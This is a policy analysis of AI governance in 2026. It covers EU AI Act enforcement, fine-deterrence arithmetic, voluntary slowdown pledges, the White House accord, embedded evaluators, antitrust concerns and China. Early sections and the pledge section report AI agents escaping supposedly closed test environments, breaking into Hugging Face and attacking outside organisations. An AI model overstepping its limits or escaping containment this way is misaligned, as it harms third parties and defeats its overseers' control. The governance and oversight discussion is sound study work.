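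A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers should comply with the law. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The law still applies to companies that refuse the code, so a free-rider here can't escape enforcement by declining to join.

The first case began before the powers took effect. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies on July 31, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, published by Reuters. In October the AI Office sent them formal requests for information after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according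 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Four months after the powers took effect, the most prominent case had not yet reached a formal investigation.

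It may also fail on a point of law, because the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market or in service. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside this exemption, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of this question.

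Both readings have some merit. A company that tests a dangerous ability in a closed environment is doing what regulators want, and a fine for the test itself might lead to less testing. But Hugging Face was a real target, and the harm to it didn't depend on whether the model was on sale. Stanciuc describes how the Commission could avoid the dispute by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far.

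A broad exemption would also encourage developers to keep their most capable models in-house for longer while using them for their own research, since fines would apply only after release. That might protect the public from misuse, but regulators would have the least power over the danger from automated AI research. Lawmakers and lawyers quoted by MLex are asking whether the law needs an update for models still in testing.

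### When a fine is large enough

Suppose that a company gains G by breaking a rule, that the fine is F, and that the company has a chance q of having to pay it. Breaking the rule is worth G − qF on average, so a company that cares only about expected earnings complies when

q × F > G

Take a company with a turnover of €50 billion. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. Suppose that the rule requires a safeguard that delays a new model, and that the model would earn the company an extra €10 billion a year, or about €27 million a day. The company would accept these delays to avoid the fine:

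| Chance of paying the full fine | Expected fine | Longest delay the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €150 million | 5 days |
| 25% | €375 million | 14 days |
| 50% | €750 million | 27 days |
| 80% | €1.2 billion | 44 days |
| 100% | €1.5 billion | 55 days |

If the safeguard took three months to build, even a fine that was sure to be imposed would not be enough. A larger company would face a larger fine, but it would probably also gain more from an early release. If the fine and the gain both grow in proportion to turnover, the delays in the table stay the same. Based on Parekh's figures for annualised revenue, the limit on the fine would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic and $2.1 billion for OpenAI.

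Breaking a rule can also improve a company's chance of winning. If it raises the chance of a €100 billion prize by two percentage points, it is worth €2 billion, more than the largest fine. Fines of this size can probably enforce duties that cost little, such as keeping records, assessing risks and answering questions. They are much less likely to make a company hold back a model it believes would put it ahead.

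The chance q depends on court rulings and the size of the fine imposed, as well as on detection. If regulators have an 80% chance of discovering a breach, then a 50% chance of convincing the courts that the Act applies, and then a 60% chance of imposing the full fine, q is 24% and the expected fine is €360 million. Settling the research exemption in the regulators' favour would raise the 50% to 100% and double the expected fine, without any change to the maximum.

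People may need to face an even higher chance of a fine. Jiang and colleagues included fines in their experiment with Chinese students. In each round, a player who gave nothing saved one unit compared with giving a fair share, but risked a fine of three. Imposing each fine cost one more unit, split among the group. Leaving aside the effect on the common target, a player in a group of five would lose on average by giving nothing once the chance of a fine passed 31%. But fines clearly changed behaviour only when that chance was above about 80%. Players who gave nothing underestimated the risk when asked whether they expected to pay. No group of ten failed to reach the target when the fine was certain.

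A company with lawyers should estimate its chance of being sanctioned better than a student in an experiment does, though it may also know better how to lower that chance. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for employees to report violations, and another for businesses that build on a developer's models. Employees are probably the more important source, because much of the evidence about an unreleased model exists only inside the company.

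In the 2026 cases, the companies themselves told officials and the public what had happened. Heavy fines for disclosed incidents could make later ones harder to discover. Suppose a company that hides a breach has a 30% chance of a €1.5 billion fine, so its expected fine is €450 million. It has a financial reason to come forward only if the fine for a disclosed breach is smaller than that. Regulators can strengthen this incentive by treating disclosure leniently or by punishing concealment separately, which the Act allows, on Righini's reading.

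### Harm that no fine can cover

Suppose next that skipping a safeguard gains the company €2 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost society €1 trillion. The expected harm is €10 billion, five times the gain, but the largest possible fine is only €1.5 billion. To deter the company, the maximum fine would have to be above 4% of turnover if the company were certain to pay, and above 8% if it had a 50% chance of paying.

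Making the company pay for the damage afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it can't pay more than it owns. If its assets are worth €100 billion and the chance of a disaster is 1%, its expected payment is only €1 billion, however large the damage. In the model by Chen and colleagues, having extra assets at stake made players contribute. Limited liability weakens that incentive for a company's owners by capping what they can lose. Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for more of the risk in advance, if an insurer would cover such a large loss.

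Unlike a fine, a power to stop the release removes the gain from it. If Europe provides a fifth of the company's €50 billion turnover, a year's exclusion from the European market puts €10 billion of sales at risk, nearly seven times the largest fine. The regulator also doesn't have to wait for harm or put a price on it. But it must know before release that the model is dangerous, and finding out can be slow. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

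Excluding a company from the European market also hurts European customers, so the company may doubt that the regulator would do it. There is also a limit to what any one market can demand. Suppose the company makes a profit of €5 billion a year in Europe. If European rules required changes that cost it €6 billion a year worldwide, it would do better to leave. If a second market of the same size adopted the same rules, leaving both would cost €10 billion a year, so the company would comply.

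Blocking a release also does nothing about models that are dangerous before release. Both of the summer's incidents began in tests, and a company excluded from Europe could keep training and using its models elsewhere.

### Governments that fear falling behind

Regulating has a downside for governments too, and other countries share the benefit. The Decision Magazine's *Europe's AI Act hits its first enforcement phase* argues that compliance costs and slower deployment may have ensured that the first company to build artificial general intelligence will not be European. It concedes that American capital and Chinese industrial policy might have ensured this anyway. The argument is also weaker when rules cover every company selling in a market, rather than only those headquartered there. An American company selling in Europe faces the same fines as a European one, although the fixed costs of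 compliance are a heavier burden for Europe's developers because they are small.

Pressure from other governments may matter more. In July the EU fined Google $1 billion under a separate law on digital markets, and President Trump responded by threatening the EU with "substantial" tariffs. In the 2013 model, punishers pay only their tax. The model leaves out retaliation such as a tariff, which in effect fines the punisher for enforcing its rules.

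To see how these costs affect the decision, suppose the expected harm from AI is 100 for Europe and 100 for the United States. European rules would reduce the harm to both by 10%, and American rules would reduce it by 50%, because the leading developers are American.

| Government | Harm it prevents at home | Cost of regulating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 10 | 6 | Regulates |
| Europe, with tariffs that cost it 5 more | 10 | 11 | Does not |
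| United States | 50 | 30 | Regulates |
| United States, if foreign rivals would replace 60% of the danger removed | 20 | 30 | Does not |

In the second row, European rules would cost 11 and prevent harm worth 20 across both jurisdictions. In the last row, American rules would cost 30 and prevent harm worth 40. Each government refuses to adopt the rules because it counts only its own share of the benefit, so the governments face the same dilemma as the companies.

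A company that expects the public to bear most of the harm has little reason to contribute. A government has more reason to, because it is supposed to count harm to its own public. But it may also count the tax revenue and military benefits of leading in AI, and it won't count harm abroad unless it chooses to.

### One regulator or several

Those who favour several regulators can point out that a company has to satisfy or outwit all of them. Suppose five jurisdictions could each fine the company 3% of its worldwide turnover, and each has an independent 30% chance of catching a breach. The chance that at least one catches it is 83%, and the expected total fine is €2.25 billion, compared with €450 million under a single regulator. If one government gives in to lobbying or tariffs, the others can still fine the company. This argument for several institutions doesn't depend on separate losses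 or on imitation.

But the regulators' chances of catching a breach are unlikely to be independent. If all five rely on the company's own disclosures, they will mostly catch the same breaches, and the chance that at least one of them catches a given breach stays close to 30%. A single regulator could also impose a fine five times as large.

The case for a single regulator is that the danger is shared, so a gap in regulation anywhere exposes everyone, as in the five-jurisdiction example. Five agencies would also compete for the few people who know how to evaluate a frontier model, and would make conflicting demands of companies. But if companies captured a single regulator, or if it misjudged the danger, nobody would be there to correct it.

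Research on shared resources such as fisheries and forests gives some support to combining local and higher-level institutions. Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, concludes that neither purely local nor purely higher-level management works well by itself. The EU already divides enforcement of its AI rules by type of system, with the AI Office alone responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities responsible for most other AI systems.

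Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest starting with several small blocs of countries and linking them into larger agreements later if necessary. Pacheco and colleagues give the example of the Western Climate Initiative, which began with a few American states and grew to include Canadian and Mexican provinces. For AI, a bloc could begin with governments that agree on the same release rules, since each market that joins makes it more expensive for a developer to leave.

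Such a bloc would have much less influence over work inside the laboratories. A government can order a company to stop a training run only if the company's computers or staff are within its reach, and for the two leading developers that mainly means the United States. European fines can make carelessness more expensive for developers in California, but at 3% of turnover they probably can't stop a project that both the company and its own government want to continue.

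## The proposals of 2026 to slow AI development together

A company that would lose by slowing down alone might still slow down if its rivals did the same. Between July and November 2026, employees and leaders of the frontier developers made several proposals to slow down together, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. These events are the best available test of the advice to let parties commit voluntarily.

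### From July to November

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to pace the whole industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown or promise one.

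On September 12 Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training.

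Three rivals endorsed the plan within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed soon afterwards that the companies need to pace frontier development. That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. None of the endorsements Berkowitz quotes set a speed or a date.

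The objections came just as quickly. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either an election tactic or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they govern. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy, and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them.

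Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In the four-company example with a threshold of three, a company that contributes alone loses 0.1 and averts nothing, even if it is certain the danger is real. A frightened company could therefore reasonably refuse to act alone while asking for rules that bind everyone. But a company that wanted rules to suit itself would also ask for binding rules.

On September 18 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, largely on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

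Eleven days later, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its text. The companies committed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking other systems
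- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves room for later laws, and Trump said the companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Sacks credits Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

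In November Amodei turned from voluntary action to legislation, proposing five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also argued that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, and rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. This report calls such a risk self-generated.

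### What the companies promised and what they did

The public record looks different once endorsements, promises and actions are separate:

| Measure | Endorsed or proposed by | Promised by | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress across the industry | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind | – | No joint limit announced |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, for every frontier developer | Anthropic | Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has begun a pilot |
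| Internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | – | The six signatories of the accord | Frontier developers have until December 31 to hire auditors |
| Laws on testing and pace | Amodei | – | Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following his framework voluntarily |

The clearest sign of slowing came on September 26, when Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. A company can pause for its own safety reasons without an agreement among rivals, so the pause is not evidence that the September endorsements had an effect.

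Other signs suggest that developers are still racing. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman had said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety, but Basu also cites reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its early-warning level for automated research, partly because of its overall rate of progress.

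The proposals may still have had some effect. Product launches and fundraising don't measure the speed of research, and a company could be moving fast but more slowly than it would have otherwise. A company's own statement that it had slowed down would be hard to check, so to show a slowdown, developers would have to publish something like the computing power they use for new models each month, or the dates on which their internal models reach agreed levels of capability.

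### A pledge with a penalty

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira describe a much stronger kind of commitment in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race for a prize, and each first chooses whether to pledge to develop safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows the cheater down. A developer that never pledged faces no penalty.

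The race works as it did in Han and colleagues' earlier model. In their example with a 60% chance of a setback, acting unsafely gave a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival did.

Pledges change this by allowing a new strategy, which is to develop safely with a partner that has also pledged and unsafely with anyone else. A developer that refuses to pledge can't exploit a rival using this strategy and earns 30 a round, while two developers that keep their pledges earn 50 each, minus the cost of arranging the agreement. In the simulations, this strategy becomes the most common one in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where developers would otherwise race even though they would earn more by being safe.

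The arrangement also leaves developers free to take risks when doing so is better for both. Pledging becomes worthwhile only at a setback risk of roughly 33%, the same point at which safety becomes better for the pair. *Voluntary safety commitments* presents this as the main advantage over punishing all unsafe conduct, since a regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because developers that weigh only their own earnings will skip the pledge in some cases where the public would want it.

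Everything then depends on the penalty. An honest developer moves at a speed of 1 and a cheater at 1.5. Suppose that the penalty takes 1 off the cheater's speed, which leaves it at 0.5. If imposing the penalty costs the honest developer 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and wins the race. If imposing it costs 1, the honest developer stops completely and the cheater wins. For the honest developer to stay ahead,

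cheater's loss of speed − punisher's loss of speed > cheater's original advantage

With these numbers, the difference must be more than 0.5. This fits the simulations, in which cheaters can persist when punishment slows the punisher as much as it slows them. An outside institution avoids the problem by punishing cheaters without slowing the honest developer. But a penalty of only 0.5 would leave the cheater as fast as an honest developer, and the simulations with that penalty produce weaker safety results.

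The accord has little of this machinery:

| | Pledge in the model | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Only if both developers pledge | To each company, for its own technology |
| What signatories promise | Safe development in every round | Controls, checks, audits and board oversight |
| Who learns of a breach | The rival or the institution that imposes penalties | The auditor and a committee of the company's own board |
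| Penalty | Slower development | None in law |

A signatory that breaks its commitments could still lose its reputation, which *Voluntary safety commitments* suggests as one possible penalty. Recruits and customers might avoid the company, as Amodei hopes they will in his race to the top. But they would have to know about the breach, and the accord sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board.

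The model is also a limited guide to four frontier developers. It covers pledges between only two players, with larger groups left to future work. In its main version, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. If the danger is shared, a company that responds to a rival's refusal by developing unsafely also endangers itself.

### A pledge that binds only if all four sign

The four companies in the earlier example face a cost of 0.1, a risk of 90% and a threshold of three. Suppose they draw up a pledge that binds only if all four sign. If they all sign, all four contribute and earn 0.9 each. If any company refuses, and we assume that nobody then contributes, each company's expected payoff is 0.1.

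| Other companies that sign | This company signs | This company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Signing never leaves the company worse off, and it gains 0.8 if the others sign too.

The pledge makes it much easier to get started. Without one, companies that compared their earnings with what a switch would bring took about 14 years to get all four contributing. Under the conditional pledge, a company that would not be the last to sign earns the same either way, so it signs or withdraws with equal probability. Reaching four signatures then takes about 28 steps, or three and a half years. If companies can't withdraw a signature, it takes about 13 steps, or 19 months. When companies calculated carefully, the wait without a pledge was far longer, but the waits with one hardly change.

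A company might still refuse if it expects the other three to contribute anyway. Three contributors are enough in this example, so the company that refused would earn 1 instead of 0.9. Refusing is worth the risk only if the company thinks there is more than an eight in nine chance that the others will contribute. It could plausibly believe this, because the other three would earn 0.9 each by contributing and only 0.1 by giving up.

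The companies could instead let the pledge take effect after three signatures. If each company has an independent 90% chance of signing, this raises the chance that the pledge takes effect from 66% to 95%. But the fourth company could then free-ride openly, and each company would prefer to be the fourth. Requiring all four signatures prevents this but gives each company a veto.

### Outsiders, secret breaches and a valuable lead

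When a pledge is easy to sign, a company's signature is little evidence that it will keep the pledge, because companies that intend to break it secretly will also sign. Companies' incentives also change once there is a developer outside the pledge.

Suppose a fifth developer refuses to take part and its work keeps the risk at 50% even when the other four hold back. Each signatory then expects 0.4, which is still better than the 0.1 it expects without the pledge. The four gain from the pledge as long as the remaining risk is below 80%. But at a 50% risk, they would be better off without the pledge if the outsider also took business worth more than 0.3 from each of them while they held back.

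Weak verification creates a different problem. With a threshold of three, a signatory that secretly stops contributing saves 0.1, and the other three still avert the disaster. It may also build a lead over them. Let L be the value of that lead if the breach stays secret, and q the chance that the others discover it. Suppose that on discovery everyone abandons the pledge, the cheater loses its lead, and each company is left with an expected 0.1. Keeping the pledge then pays when

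q > (c + L) / (r + L)

With a cost of 0.1 and a risk of 90%, the companies need these chances of discovery:

| Value of the lead, as a multiple of the company's endowment | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 79% |

Even poor monitoring is enough if a lead is worth nothing, but monitoring has to catch most breaches if a lead could make the company several times as rich.

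These figures are probably too optimistic, because the threat to abandon the pledge isn't very believable. After the three honest companies discover the cheating, they can still avert the disaster by themselves, and each would lose 0.8 by abandoning the pledge. A cheater that understood this would expect them to keep it. A penalty that falls only on the cheater, such as a fine from a regulator, doesn't require the others to harm themselves.

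If averting the danger requires all four companies to hold back, a secret breach is less tempting. A company that cheated would bring back the 90% risk and reduce its expected earnings from 0.9 to 0.1, so it would break the pledge only for a lead worth more than 0.8. This assumes the company believes the risk is that high, and a company that could gain a valuable lead has a motive to believe it is lower.

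### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification with embedded evaluators, who would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models are aligned. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, which matters because a company could break a promise about pace long before it had a model to release.

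This would also help with the kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm holds back only if it can find out soon enough when the other stops doing so. An evaluator could confirm to rivals that a company is keeping its pledge without showing them its designs. To do this, it must report to someone outside the company. A confidential report to the board can improve the company's own safety, but it gives rivals no reason to keep holding back.

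In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would be independent enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects a relationship more like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

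His most concrete objection is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators' independence is in doubt if people invested in the company pay them similar salaries, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much while doing similar work beside its staff will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

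In the four-company example, evaluators who discover and report 80% of breaches could protect the pledge even if the lead were worth three times a company's endowment. If they discover 80% but report only half of those, rivals have a 40% chance of finding out about a breach, and the pledge is safe only if the lead is worth less than about 0.43 of the endowment. Skilled evaluators who are reluctant to upset their hosts would therefore add much less protection than their access suggests.

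METR has published findings that its hosts might have preferred to avoid, including that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning level. So voluntary evaluators can be useful before any law exists. But publishing a finding doesn't stop a project, and a company that dislikes the findings could end the arrangement. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. He and Karpf disagree mainly over who should write the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

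### When restraint looks like a cartel

Four companies can reach an agreement much more easily than twenty. They have only six pairwise relationships to manage, compared with 190. They can watch one another closely, and each knows that the agreement may depend on its participation. Economists would worry for the same reasons that four companies could form a cartel. In the market experiments by Oechssler and colleagues, the pairs that learned restraint raised their own profits at their customers' expense.

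The plaintiffs in the antitrust case make essentially this complaint. They argue that slower progress reduces the value of the subscriptions they pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. They object to companies agreeing among themselves to replace competition with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

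The plaintiffs would allow each company to slow down alone, which it has little reason to do, but forbid the agreement that would give it a reason. It is also unclear whether any agreement exists. Three executives publicly praised an essay, and a court would have to decide whether that was an agreement or only a shared opinion.

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated safety discussions between companies or issued a "narrow waiver" for some of those discussions. The case for an exemption is strongest for a joint limit on pace, because the companies can't set one without discussing their plans, and none of them has much reason to slow down without knowing what the others will do. Fear of lawsuits could stop such talks even if the final agreement would have been lawful.

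But many safety measures don't need an exemption. A company can admit evaluators, publish incidents and hire auditors without consulting its rivals. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting this work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to one, because such powerful companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

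An example shows why his concern is reasonable. Suppose each of the four companies spends 10 a year on computing power to keep up with the others. If they all agree to halve this spending, each saves 5 and none loses customers to a rival. Their customers wait longer for better models and together lose 30. A disaster would cost the public 1,000, so for everyone outside the companies the agreement is worth having only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than three percentage points.

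If slowing down together is profitable, the companies would sign an agreement to do so even if it made nobody safer. In the collective-risk dilemma, by contrast, a player always gives up something by contributing. The companies' willingness to sign is therefore no evidence that the restraint is worth what others lose by it, and somebody else has to judge whether it is.

An exemption could solve part of the cartel problem if it covered only specific safety measures, excluded prices and customers, and expired unless the government renewed it. A public body could also approve the terms. Amodei's version is looser, since he wrote that the government would not have to take part in the discussions. A law setting the same speed limit for every developer would avoid the problem more completely, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with one another. It would also bind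 a company that refused to sign a pledge.

His turn to legislation in November therefore makes sense for both reasons, although it doesn't satisfy critics who think the industry shouldn't shape its own rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The government could use these powers without offering the companies an exemption in return.

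### Chinese developers outside the pledge

A law or pledge that covers only American developers leaves out their Chinese rivals. Berkowitz reports that Sacks and others responded to the September proposals by arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz also reports that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He also believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. These statements are hard to reconcile if Chinese developers are only months behind.

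Suppose American developers would reach a critical level in 12 months at full speed and Chinese developers in 18. The Americans can then delay by up to six months without falling behind. If they delay by 18 months, they arrive in month 30, a year after the Chinese. To gain the time Amodei wants, the United States would have to reach an agreement with China or slow Chinese development some other way.

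Amodei supports both an agreement and continued export controls on China. If the controls halved Chinese developers' speed, those developers would need 36 months, and the Americans could delay by up to two years. If the controls slowed them to three-quarters of their original speed, they would need 24 months, and the Americans could delay by up to one year. The controls might also make China less willing to negotiate.

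Whether a delay longer than the lead is worthwhile depends on how bad losing the lead would be compared with a disaster, so people who agree about every probability can still disagree about pacing. In a hypothetical case, a longer slowdown lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% but raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10% to 40%. Because the increase is three times the reduction, the slowdown is worthwhile only if a disaster would be more than three times as bad as losing the lead.

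The two governments have had some contact. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help both sides respond to an accident, but it couldn't show whether either was secretly training more powerful models. Embedded evaluators could look for secret training, but they need access to a company's offices and systems. The United States and China would find it much harder to grant each other that access than two companies in California would.
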